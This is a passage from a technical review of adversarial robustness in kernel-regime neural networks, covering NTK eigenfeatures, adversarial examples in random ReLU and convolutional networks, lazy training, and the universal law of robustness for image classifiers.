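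The labels affect an eigenfeature only through vᵢᵀY. With two classes this is a single number that sets the eigenfeature's sign and size, so its decision boundary depends only on the kernel and the training inputs. Since Θ(X, X)vᵢ = μᵢvᵢ, the eigenfeature's values on the training inputs are vᵢ(vᵢᵀY), the component of the labels along vᵢ. Their inner product with Y is (vᵢᵀY)² ≥ 0, so no eigenfeature is negatively correlated with the training labels, and held-out inputs are needed to establish which ones are useful.

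With ten classes, vᵢᵀY is a list of ten numbers, all multiplied by the scalar Θ(x, X)vᵢ. If the scalar is positive, the eigenfeature predicts the class with the largest number, and if negative, the class with the smallest. A single eigenfeature can thus predict only two of the ten classes, so its accuracy on balanced data cannot exceed 20%.

The gradient splits in the same way as the prediction: ∇f(x) = Σᵢ ∇f⁽ⁱ⁾(x). For the cross-entropy loss with two classes, the gradient is (σ(f(x)) − ŷ)∇f(x), where σ is the sigmoid and ŷ is the label written as 0 or 1. The same expression holds for each eigenfeature by itself, so

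∇ₓL(f(x), y) = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇ₓL(f⁽ⁱ⁾(x), y), with αᵢ = (σ(f(x)) − ŷ) / (σ(f⁽ⁱ⁾(x)) − ŷ).

The numerator and denominator always have the same sign, so every αᵢ is positive. If the full model correctly outputs 1 for an input of class +1, and an eigenfeature contributes almost nothing to that output, then αᵢ is about 0.27/0.5 = 0.54. An l2 attack, which moves along the gradient, is therefore a sum of parts that each belong to one eigenfeature. An FGSM perturbation does not split this way, because FGSM takes the sign of the summed gradients.

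### Why large eigenvalues go with robustness

The linear kernel Θ(x, x′) = x · x′ illustrates the connection. It is not the NTK of a ReLU network, but the whole calculation is short. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let uᵢ = Xᵀvᵢ/√μᵢ, which is a vector of length 1 in input space. Then Θ(x, X)vᵢ = √μᵢ (uᵢ · x), and the eigenfeature is

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (vᵢᵀY / √μᵢ) (uᵢ · x).

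The eigenfunction changes sign where uᵢ · x = 0, so the distance from x to its decision boundary is |uᵢ · x|. The squared distances of the n training inputs sum to μᵢ, so the typical (root-mean-square) distance is √(μᵢ/n). If the data have mean zero, the uᵢ are the principal components of the training data, and μᵢ/n is the variance along uᵢ.

With 100 training inputs, an eigenfeature with eigenvalue 400 has a typical distance to the boundary of 2, and one with eigenvalue 1 has a typical distance of 0.1. If the projections uᵢ · x follow a Gaussian distribution, an l2 perturbation of length 0.2 reaches the boundary for about 8% of inputs when the eigenvalue is 400 and for about 95% when it is 1.

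An eigenfeature's usefulness depends on how well the direction uᵢ separates the classes, not on its eigenvalue, since a direction with large variance may be unrelated to the label. Using the correlation-based definition, Goh showed that the worst-case correlation between uᵢ and the label under an l2 budget of ε is the clean correlation minus ε/√(μᵢ/n). In the example, the subtracted term is 0.1 for the eigenvalue of 400 and 2 for the eigenvalue of 1. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the eigenfeature with eigenvalue 1 cannot be robust at this budget, however well it predicts labels on clean data.

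Goh also plotted the robustness and usefulness of each direction for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The low-variance directions were both less robust and less useful. No single direction was clearly useful and fragile, and such features appeared only when Goh combined several directions. The linear kernel therefore explains why small eigenvalues go with fragility, but it does not by itself produce many useful fragile eigenfeatures on real images.

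The relation is looser under an l∞ budget. The largest shift the attacker can make in uᵢ · x is ε times the sum of the absolute values of uᵢ's entries, and this shift lies between ε and ε√d. If two directions have equal variance, the one spread over all pixels is therefore easier to attack than the one concentrated on a few.

For nonlinear kernels, Singh and colleagues show that if the kernel's gradient varies smoothly with x, a perturbation of limited size changes f⁽ⁱ⁾ by at most order 1/μᵢ. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that eigenfeatures with small eigenvalues change much. The smoothness assumption also fails for the two-layer ReLU kernel, which has a kink wherever x points in the same direction as a training input. The paper's numerical check agreed with the bound, but it used a linear model on 100-dimensional Gaussian data, so it tested only the linear kernel. The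 evidence for ReLU networks therefore comes mainly from experiments.

### Robustness at the top of the spectrum

Tsilivis and Kempe computed eigenfeatures for the kernels of seven networks, five fully connected with depths from 1 to 5 and two convolutional with depths of 1 and 2. They used 10,000 training images for each of two tasks, ten-class MNIST and cars against aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. For each of the 100 eigenfeatures with the largest eigenvalues, they plotted its accuracy on held-out images and its accuracy after an FGSM attack on that eigenfeature alone.

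In every kernel and on both datasets, the robust eigenfeatures tended to be at the top of the spectrum. Many lower eigenfeatures classified clean images better than chance but had almost no accuracy under attack. Tsilivis and Kempe also displayed the gradients as images. For a picture of a car, the gradients of the first five eigenfeatures looked similar across all seven kernels. The fourth seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. The gradients of the useful but fragile eigenfeatures looked like random noise.

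The similarity across kernels might help explain why adversarial examples transfer between architectures, which the kernel's independence from the random seed cannot explain. However, the visual comparison covers only the top five eigenfeatures, which are mostly robust, whereas an attack gains most from fragile ones. The plots show that different kernels have similar numbers of fragile eigenfeatures, but not that the same perturbation would flip them in each kernel.

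Ilyas and colleagues have more direct evidence on transfer, though from practical networks. They trained five architectures on fixed-target images perturbed against a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after standard training. This suggests that adversarial examples transfer when two networks use similar fragile features.

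FGSM gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a stronger attack might break some of the eigenfeatures near the top. The 100 eigenfeatures measured are only 1% of the 10,000 in each kernel matrix. The eigenvectors also depend on which training images are sampled, particularly where neighbouring eigenvalues are nearly equal, so an individual eigenfeature far down the spectrum may not reappear in a new sample. The division into a robust top and a fragile remainder is likely to be more stable than any single eigenfeature.

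Principal components of raw pixels, which involve no neural kernel, show a similar pattern. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the last 1,024 of the 3,072 components of CIFAR-10 contain only 0.02% of the variance, too little for robust classification even of the training images. Some low-variance directions are still useful for ordinary classification. Classifiers that use only the first few components generalize poorly, so the most robust directions are not enough for high accuracy.

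Attacks can use other directions more than the most fragile ones. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that adversarial perturbations had very little of their length along the top components, and that individual middle components contributed more than individual components at the bottom. This pattern can also occur with the linear kernel, where an eigenfeature's slope is |vᵢᵀY|/√μᵢ. Even an eigenfeature with a tiny eigenvalue contributes little to the attack if the labels have almost no component along vᵢ.

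### Robust eigenfeatures are learned first

Because training fits the components with large eigenvalues first, robust eigenfeatures tend to enter the prediction early and fragile ones late.

The effect on the gradient can be large. Suppose a linear kernel has a robust eigenfeature with eigenvalue 400 and a fragile one with eigenvalue 1, and the labels have equal components along both eigenvectors. When the learning rate times the training time is 0.01, training has fitted 98% of the robust component and 1% of the fragile one. The robust eigenfeature's slope is then about five times that of the fragile one. By the end of training, the slopes are proportional to 1/√400 and 1/√1, so the fragile eigenfeature is 20 times as steep and almost completely determines the direction of an l2 attack.

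In wide two-layer networks and their kernels, Tsilivis and Kempe saw that the loss gradient for a CIFAR-10 image had visible structure early in training but looked like noise later. They argue that accuracy and robustness seem to trade off during training because the network first fits useful robust features and then adds useful fragile ones.

However, stopping training early does not produce a robust model on every dataset. Singh and colleagues prove that, for linear models on fixed features, the directions fitted first are robust only if they align with the true signal. If the label depends mainly on a low-variance direction, a model that stops early has low accuracy even without an attack.

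### Keeping only the robust eigenfeatures

If fragile eigenfeatures cause the vulnerability, removing them might eliminate it. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this by ranking a kernel's eigenfeatures by each one's robust accuracy on a validation set, under FGSM with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They then built a series of models, each the sum of the r most robust eigenfeatures with their original eigenvalues. They measured each model's accuracy on clean images, on FGSM and ten-step PGD examples computed from that model, and on examples computed from the full kernel.

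On cars and aeroplanes, the reduced models gained some robustness, which peaked at one value of r and declined beyond it. On ten-class MNIST, no value of r gave a model that was both robust and non-trivially accurate. Tsilivis and Kempe concluded that the robust features of a standard model are unlikely to be enough, and that some form of data augmentation, such as adversarial training, seems necessary. Adversarial training of a finite network can also change the kernel's eigenvectors, whereas the reduced models can only use existing ones.

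The difference between the two tasks has several possible causes. An MNIST eigenfeature can predict only two of the ten digits, so a useful model needs many of them, and the robust accuracy of each one alone is a poor guide to how they perform together. Even in the binary task, the sum of individually robust eigenfeatures may not be robust, because one perturbation can shift all of them at once. The MNIST perturbation budget was also much larger. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation of l2 length 8.4, nearly the length of a typical MNIST image, compared with 1.74 for the CIFAR-10 budget. The experiment therefore does not show that ten-class problems in general lack enough robust eigenfeatures.

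Similar attempts outside the NTK have had mixed results. For linear classifiers, *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) found that training often puts large weights on low-variance components. Dropping these components made the classifiers significantly more robust and slightly less accurate.

With deep networks the gains have been much smaller. Singh and colleagues projected the last-hidden-layer features of trained ResNet-18 networks onto a few eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix. They kept the eigenvectors for which the eigenvalue times the squared alignment with the output weights was largest, so a direction had to be both large and relevant. On CIFAR-10, the projection raised the robust accuracy of a network with standard training from 1.0% to 4.4% under PGD with a budget of 8/255, but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.3% to 88.5%.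 It raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 42.2% to 43.3%. Most of the vulnerability evidently arises before the last layer or within the directions the method keeps.

### The architecture also matters

Eigenvalues rank the eigenfeatures of one kernel, but another kernel has different eigenfeatures and may be more robust overall. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked kernel classifiers on several image datasets with AutoPGD, a stronger version of PGD with an adaptive step size, and with a gradient-free attack. As the perturbation budget grew, the kernel classifiers lost accuracy more slowly than neural networks with standard training. At nearly the same clean accuracy, the gap reached as much as 40 percentage points in multiclass tasks and 70 in binary ones. The study used Gaussian, Laplacian and other classical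 kernels, not NTKs, so its results do not contradict the 0% robust accuracy of wide two-layer networks. They do mean that a fixed kernel is not enough on its own to make a classifier fragile.

An architecture can also make a kernel less robust by restricting which input directions the kernel can use. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for a training set of two images, x with label +1 and −x with label −1. They compared the NTK of a two-layer fully connected network with that of a two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling, which averages the output over all image positions. This pooling makes the convolutional kernel shift-invariant, so the prediction does not change when an image is moved sideways and the pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other.

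For the fully connected kernel with a trained first layer, the prediction at an image z is proportional to

Θ(z, x) − Θ(z, −x) = ½ z · x,

because the two terms that contain the angle cancel. The decision boundary is therefore a hyperplane perpendicular to x, and if x has length 1, each training image lies at distance 1 from it. The convolutional kernel compares every patch of z with every patch of x in the same way and averages the results. The prediction is again linear, but after averaging over all positions it depends on z only through the sum of its pixels. As long as the kernel matrix is invertible, the boundary is perpendicular to the vector of all ones, whatever x looks like.

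The margin between the two classes is then the difference between the images' DC components, where the DC component is the sum of the pixels divided by √d. Let x be an image whose pixels are all grey (0) except for one white pixel (1). Its DC component is 1/√d, so the margin is 2/√d, compared with 2 for the fully connected kernel. An attacker can reach the boundary by lowering every pixel by 1/d. In a 32 × 32 image, this changes each pixel by less than a thousandth, and the whole perturbation has length 1/32, compared with 1 for the fully connected kernel.

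The factor of √d comes from the single-dot image and does not apply to all convolutional kernels or all data. If x is uniformly bright, its DC component equals its length and the two kernels have the same margin. If its pixels sum to zero, the shift-invariant kernel cannot separate x from −x. The theorem also requires global average pooling, since a convolutional kernel without it is generally not shift-invariant. The theorem is therefore compatible with the measurements by Tsilivis and Kempe, whose plots differed little between fully connected and convolutional kernels.

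Singla and colleagues found the same tendency in finite networks trained on real images. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, fully connected networks were considerably more robust than shift-invariant convolutional ones. Making the convolutional networks less shift-invariant made them more robust. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ResNet and VGG networks were less robust than AlexNet and transformers, which are less shift-invariant. These architectures also differ in many other ways, however.

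## Why do networks that stay close to their random initialization have adversarial examples?

A wide network starts training as a random function, and in the kernel regime its weights move so little that much of this function's slope remains after training. That slope alone can make the network vulnerable. For an input with d coordinates, an adversarial perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's length is usually enough to reverse the sign of a random network's output. From 2020 onwards, theorists proved this for increasingly general random networks. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to trained networks whose weights stay near their initial values. This vulnerability comes from the random initialization rather than patterns in the data, so it is separate from the kernel's fragile eigenfeatures. Initializing the network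 so that its output is zero removes it.

### A random linear function

Let f(x) = w · x, where x has length 1 and the d coordinates of w are independent standard Gaussians. The output is then also a standard Gaussian, so its size is typically about 1. The gradient is w, whose length is about √d. Moving x along or against the gradient therefore changes the output by about √d per unit of distance, and a step of about |f(x)|/√d can flip its sign. Because f is linear, no shorter l2 perturbation can do so. The step is typically about 1/√d, which is 3.6% of the input's length for a 784-pixel MNIST digit and 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates.

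The output depends only on the component of w along x, whereas the attacker can use all d components. The attacker needs a relative perturbation of about |f(x)|/S(x), where S(x) = ‖x‖ · ‖∇f(x)‖ is the sensitivity. Here the output is of order 1 and the sensitivity is of order √d, so the required relative perturbation is of order 1/√d. An adversarial example here means a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign, because a random function is not an accurate classifier.

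### Why random ReLU networks are nearly linear

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that random ReLU networks also have adversarial examples if their depth is fixed and every layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack follows the gradient continuously. Because the path may curve, the proof only has to show that the gradient never becomes short. Near the input x, few of the clearly active neurons switch off. A random weight matrix with many more columns than rows still reaches every output direction when a large share of its columns are removed, so the gradient keeps a fixed share of its length.

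Earlier explanations relied on the data distribution. On a high-dimensional sphere, for example, most inputs lie close to a decision boundary of any classifier that assigns a sizeable share of the inputs to each class. Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any fixed nonzero input, even when some other classifier for the problem is robust. They also trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even from odd MNIST digits, scaling every image to length 28 so that 1/√d of its length equals 1. For most of 1,000 sampled images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. The theorem does not cover these networks, which had equally wide hidden layers and trained weights.

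For two-layer networks, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that the attacker needs to compute the gradient only once. This requires the gradient to keep its direction as well as its length. Suppose f(x) is positive and that, along the whole step, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most a fraction r of its length. Each unit of distance then lowers the output by at least (1 − r)‖∇f(x)‖, so the sign flips within a distance of

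|f(x)| / ((1 − r) ‖∇f(x)‖).

With r = 0.15, this is at most 18% further than for a linear function.

In the network f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(wᵣ · x, 0), with random signs aᵣ, standard Gaussian weights wᵣ and an input x of length 1, the contributions of the m neurons largely cancel, so the output is roughly Gaussian with variance 1/2. The gradient is (1/√m) times the sum of aᵣwᵣ over the active neurons. About half of the neurons are active and each wᵣ has squared length of about d, so the gradient's length is about √(d/2). The ratio of the output's size to the gradient's length is again about 1/√d.

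A step of length 1/√d turns the input by about 1/√d radians. A neuron switches on or off if the input crosses the plane perpendicular to its weight vector, which happens for a fraction 1/(π√d) of the neurons, or 1.1% when the input has 784 coordinates. The contributions of these neurons have random signs, and together they change the gradient by about 15% of its length with 784 coordinates, or 11% with 3,072. The network is therefore nearly linear over the distance the attacker needs, even though its activation function has a kink.

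This estimate assumes a direction chosen independently of the weights, but the gradient depends on them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change in gradient for all directions at once. They cover the surrounding ball with a fine grid, bound the change at each grid point and add up the probabilities that the bound fails. A wider network needs a finer grid, so their theorem sets an upper limit on the width. In their experiments, a gradient step flipped the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples once the dimension and the width both exceeded about 50. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, though at larger dimensions and widths.

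For ReLU networks, the attacker doesn't need the gradient at x. Since max(u, 0) = u/2 + |u|/2, half of each neuron's response is linear, and these halves add up to a linear function with gradient Σᵣ aᵣwᵣ / (2√m). Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along this fixed direction also works, so one perturbation and its negative are enough for nearly all inputs. By the estimates above, the step has to be about √2 times as long as one along the gradient at x. The direction depends on the random weights, and two networks with different seeds have almost perpendicular gradients, so these perturbations do not transfer between seeds, unlike those that Tsilivis and Kempe computed from the kernel.

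### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the single-step result to networks of any fixed depth. The extension holds under the mild condition that each layer's width is at most a fixed power of any other's. The constant in the perturbation size grows exponentially with depth.

Random networks must have some limit on depth to have adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers of a suitable large width is, with probability at least 0.9, almost constant on the unit sphere. Each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between inputs. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one wide layer, 60 degrees after two, and close to 0 degrees after very many. Such a deep network has no adversarial examples only because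 it gives nearly the same output for every input.

Earlier results held only up to a maximum width, so exponentially wide networks might still have been more robust. This gap matters for the kernel regime because in the infinite-width limit the initial function is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the width limit, and their result also covers Gaussian processes. They track the function only along the gradient instead of in every direction. The gradient at x depends on the weights through a few projections, and once these are fixed, the rest of the weights are still Gaussian and independent of them. This gives the joint distribution of the outputs at x and at the perturbed input. They also note that a very deep network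 whose output takes both signs on sizeable parts of the sphere must have adversarial examples, though a single gradient step might not find them.

Daniely (2025) later treated convolutional networks in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, using the symmetry of the random weights. Applying the same rotation to the channel values at every image position does not change the distribution of the network's output. If the output is positive for a sizeable share of the rotated inputs and negative for another, an isoperimetric inequality implies that almost every rotated input is close to one with the opposite sign. The proof gives no method for finding that nearby input, but Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step is enough to find such an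 input when the activations are smooth. Both theorems need many input channels to give a useful guarantee, so they do not strictly cover colour images, which have three.

| Theorem | Random networks | Condition on width | Perturbation relative to input length | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | 1/√d, up to log factors | gradient flow |
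| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | from about d log² d to exp(d^0.24) | order 1/√d | one gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, smooth | less than exponential in d | order 1/√d | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | narrowest layer above a power of the log of the widest | order 1/√d | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | almost any activation, fixed depth | grows with d, no upper limit | s/√d, where s may grow arbitrarily slowly | one gradient step |
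| Daniely | convolutional ReLU, fixed depth | no upper limit | at most about 1/√(input channels), up to log factors | existence only |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth, fixed depth | channels may not grow much between layers | order 1/√d | one gradient step |

### Why training near the initialization does not help

Wang and colleagues applied the argument to trained two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights and inputs of length 1. Each neuron's weight vector may move at most C₀/√m from its Gaussian starting point, where C₀ does not grow with the width m or the dimension d. The width must be at least d^2.4 and at most of order exp(d^0.24). With high probability over the initialization, a gradient step of order 1/√d flips the sign of the network's output at a given input for every choice of weights within this distance. The result therefore holds for any training algorithm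 that keeps the weights within this distance, including adversarial training. When perturbations of this order are allowed, up to log factors, all such networks have a robust error of at least 90% on any data distribution on the unit sphere.

The argument survives training because small weight changes affect the output and the gradient on different scales:

- **Output.** As usual in lazy training, the small movements add up to a change of order 1 in the output, here at most C₀.
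- **Gradient.** The initial gradient has length √(d/2). The movement of the weight vectors changes it by at most C₀. Training can also switch a neuron on or off, but only if wᵣ · x started within C₀/√m of zero. This is true of only about √m of the m neurons, up to a constant, and their effect on the gradient is small compared with √d.
- **Change along the step.** Few neurons switch when both the weights and the input move slightly, so the gradient remains nearly constant.

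The sign therefore flips within a distance of roughly (1 + C₀)/√(d/2). This distance is small if √d is large compared with C₀, a condition that small images can fail to meet. With 784 pixels, the initial gradient has length about 20. If C₀ is 10 and training raises the output to 10, the estimated distance is about half the length of the input.

The width condition is also hard to satisfy. With 784 pixels, d^2.4 in the lower limit is 8.8 million, while exp(d^0.24) in the upper limit is only 141. If the constant in the upper limit is 1, no width meets both limits until the input has about 3 million coordinates. The upper limit probably reflects the method of proof, since Montanari and Wu needed no upper limit for untrained networks. For ordinary image sizes, the evidence therefore comes from experiments.

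### Experiments with restricted weights

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, using 12,665 training and 2,115 test images from MNIST. They varied the image size d from 25 to 784 pixels and used widths m of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They stopped training as soon as any neuron had moved by C₀/√m, with C₀ between 10 and 40. Every network still had a test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that changed the classification, relative to the input's length, shrank like 1/√d, and the gradient grew like √d, as the theorem predicts. Networks with a larger C₀ required larger perturbations.

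They then trained networks adversarially. After each update, they moved any weight vector that was too far from its initialization back to the permitted distance. With a width of 1,000 and C₀ = 10, robust accuracy under PGD fell sharply once the perturbation budget passed about 5/√d and reached zero slightly above that. For full-size images, 5/√d is 18% of the input's length. This is five times the typical distance for a random linear function, but it shrinks with dimension at the same rate.

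The last experiment fixed the dimension at 784 and the budget at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move from initialization. Networks whose weights could move slightly further than about 25/√m became completely robust to PGD, while for smaller distances robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero. This architecture can therefore represent robust solutions to the task, but the restriction on the weights excludes them.

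Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. The experiment does not settle this, because the threshold shrinks like 1/√m, the usual rate in lazy training. At a width of 1,000, a movement of 25/√m, or 0.79, could switch up to 57% of the neurons on a given input, so the kernel could change a lot. If the same threshold held at a width of one million, the movement would be 0.025 and could switch only about 2%. Such a network would be robust at this budget and still close to its tangent kernel. This is compatible with the theorem, which fixes C₀ and lets the dimension grow.

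### The random part and the learned part

The kernel formula separates what the network starts with from what it learns. If f₀ is the random function at initialization, the prediction after training time t is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−λΘ(X, X)t)) (Y − f₀(X)).

Training adds to the initial network f₀ a kernel regression on the residuals Y − f₀(X), the labels minus the initial outputs. The trained network's gradient with respect to the input is therefore the gradient of f₀ plus a weighted sum of the kernel gradients ∇ₓΘ(x, xᵢ).

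By the end of training, the learned part has corrected the values of f₀ at all training inputs, but it generally does not cancel the slope of f₀. For a fully connected ReLU kernel, ∇ₓΘ(x, xᵢ) is a combination of x and xᵢ. The learned gradient therefore lies in the space spanned by x and the training inputs, and training does not change the component of ∇f₀(x) perpendicular to this space. With 100 training images of 784 pixels, this component accounts for about 87% or more of the squared length of ∇f₀(x). A large dataset may span the whole input space, so that the learned part can affect every direction, but the squared loss on clean inputs does not penalize the slope.

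If a pixel is black in every training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first-layer weights attached to it is zero, so gradient descent leaves those weights at their random initial values. An attacker can then change the pixel to alter the network's output, even though the pixel contains no information about the training labels.

Shrinking the initial weights makes the random part smaller. If only the first layer is trained, the kernel depends on which neurons are active and not on the size of their weights, so dividing the initial weights by 100 divides f₀ and its gradient by 100 and leaves the initial kernel unchanged. The kernel formula predicts only the learned part, so the small standard deviation Tsilivis and Kempe used, 0.01, helps explain why their attack could succeed without knowledge of the seed. But when the initial weights are smaller, the same movement switches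 more neurons, so the network has to be wider to stay lazy.

The mirror initialization that Hou and colleagues use avoids this problem, because it makes f₀ and its gradient zero everywhere. The proof by Wang and colleagues then no longer applies, because it relies on a large initial gradient. The network has only the gradient that it learns, and Bombari and colleagues proved that some NTK models with zero initial output are robust. Others are vulnerable, such as Tsilivis and Kempe's networks, whose robust accuracy fell to 0% even though their random part was small.

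This distinction also matters to a dispute about adversarial training. In 2019, Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training of wide networks can reach a low robust training error, assuming that a robust classifier exists near the initialization. Wang and colleagues argue that their own theorem may show this assumption to be false, if one ignores some differences between the two settings. They consider these differences potentially unimportant, but one of them is whether the output weights are tied. This could be decisive, because a mirror initialization cancels the initial output by pairing neurons with opposite output weights.

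### Width, depth and the scale of the initial weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied how architecture and initialization affect perturbation stability. This is the first-order change in the output when the input moves to a random point within a distance ε, averaged over those random points, the inputs and the initial weights. A lower value means a more stable network. Dohmatob and Bietti use a related measure to compare training regimes.

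This is a weaker notion than adversarial robustness. On average, a random perturbation has a smaller effect than the worst one by a factor of about √(πd/2), which is 35 for an MNIST digit and 70 for a CIFAR-10 image. The measure does rank networks of the same input dimension by the average length of their gradients, but it ignores the size of the output that the attacker has to overcome.

For fully connected ReLU networks with L layers of width m in the lazy regime, one upper bound on perturbation stability contains the term √(L³m) · exp(−m/L³). As the width increases, this term rises until m = L³/2 and then falls toward zero, so the bound approaches a constant. Earlier bounds grew roughly as √m, which suggested that wider networks were less robust. In experiments on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384, perturbation stability also rose and then fell as width increased.

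The effect of depth depends on the initialization. Under He initialization, where the weights have variance 2/m, the bound grows polynomially with depth. Under LeCun initialization, with variance 1/m, each additional layer also multiplies the bound by 1/√2, so deeper networks appear more robust. Zhu and colleagues observed both trends in networks with 2 to 10 layers.

At initialization, however, the advantage of LeCun weights is only a matter of scale. Dividing all weights of a ReLU network by √2 multiplies its output by a positive constant, which doesn't change the sign of the output at any input, so the adversarial examples stay the same. After training, the scale can matter because the labels are fixed at ±1 while the random part of the function is smaller.

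The same effect complicates their comparison of lazy and non-lazy training. Two-layer networks in the non-lazy regime had a much lower perturbation stability, which fell further as the width increased. To reach this regime, Zhu and colleagues used initial weights with a standard deviation of 1/m², which makes the random part almost zero. The experiment therefore changed both the initial function and the training regime, and the improvement in robustness could come from either.

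## Does adding parameters make kernel-regime models robust?

Adding parameters is not enough to make a kernel-regime model robust. To fit noisy labels with a smooth function, a model needs at least roughly as many parameters as the number of training examples times the input dimension. Bombari and colleagues proved that random features models with most common activation functions stay sensitive to small input changes even when they have far more parameters than that minimum. But the NTK model of a two-layer network becomes insensitive at about the minimum if its activation function φ is even, meaning φ(−u) = φ(u). This guarantee applies only to datasets with fewer examples than input dimensions, and the model's predictions on new inputs are then close to zero.

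### The universal law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f), is the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of inputs. If inputs have length 1, the sensitivity at any input is at most Lip(f). Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small model cannot fit noisy data without a large Lipschitz constant. With n training examples, d input dimensions and p parameters,

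Lip(f) ≥ c √(nd/p),

where c depends on the noise and on how closely f fits it, and also contains logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every function in the model class at once, whatever the training method.

The law has three main conditions. First, the labels must contain noise, and the training error of f must be below the noise level by a fixed margin. The law therefore need not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. Second, the parameters must not be extremely large. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a moderate Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

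The Lipschitz constant can stay bounded as n and d grow only if p is at least of order nd. For MNIST, nd is 60,000 × 784, or about 4.7 × 10⁷, and for CIFAR-10 it is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5 × 10⁸. Fitting the labels alone takes about n parameters. If we ignore the factor c, the Lipschitz constant of a CIFAR-10 model is at least 55 with 50,000 parameters, at least 10 with 1.5 million, and at least 1 with 150 million.

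The proof counts the functions in the model class. Suppose the labels are random signs and f has Lipschitz constant L. To fit the data, f must equal +1 at about half of the training inputs and −1 at the others. By isoperimetry, f cannot take both values often, so it takes one of them with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that f fits all n examples is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). If the class contains N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N · exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless log N is at least nd/L². A class with p bounded parameters contains about exp(p) distinguishable functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Fitting the data therefore requires p ≥ nd/L², or L ≥ √(nd/p).

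Bubeck and Sellke also describe a function that attains the bound, so no stronger law of this generality is possible. The function has a smooth bump of height yᵢ at each training input xᵢ. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so the bumps do not overlap and the slope stays bounded. Each bump needs d numbers for its position and one for its height, so the function has n(d + 1) parameters.

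This function memorizes the training labels with a small Lipschitz constant, but it is useless as a classifier. A new random input is also more than a distance of 1 from every training input, so the function is zero there.

### How literally to take the numbers

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives explicit constants for the law. For Gaussian inputs, the proven lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most √(nd/p)/512, which is 0.11 for a model with as many parameters as examples and inputs of CIFAR-10's dimension. Any function that goes from −1 to +1 between two inputs of length 1 already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The law therefore describes how the required model size grows with n and d, but it does not rule out any particular network on these datasets.

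The right value of d is also unclear. Images occupy a small part of pixel space, and Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that MNIST has an effective dimension slightly above 10. With d between 15 and 150, the law would require 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters for MNIST. In an earlier experiment with adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at about 3 × 10⁶. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison of the law with this experiment highly speculative, since the experiment measured robust test accuracy under an l∞ budget and the law concerns training error and l2 slopes.

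The factor d comes from the distribution of the inputs. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry condition, and their bound for arbitrary bounded inputs is only of order √(n/p). Any model with about n parameters satisfies it. Peter studied an intermediate case, inputs with heavier, exponential tails. The original bound still holds for these inputs if p times a logarithmic factor is at most 61n. For much larger models the proven bound falls to order n√d/p, so it rules out a bounded Lipschitz constant only below about n√d parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10.

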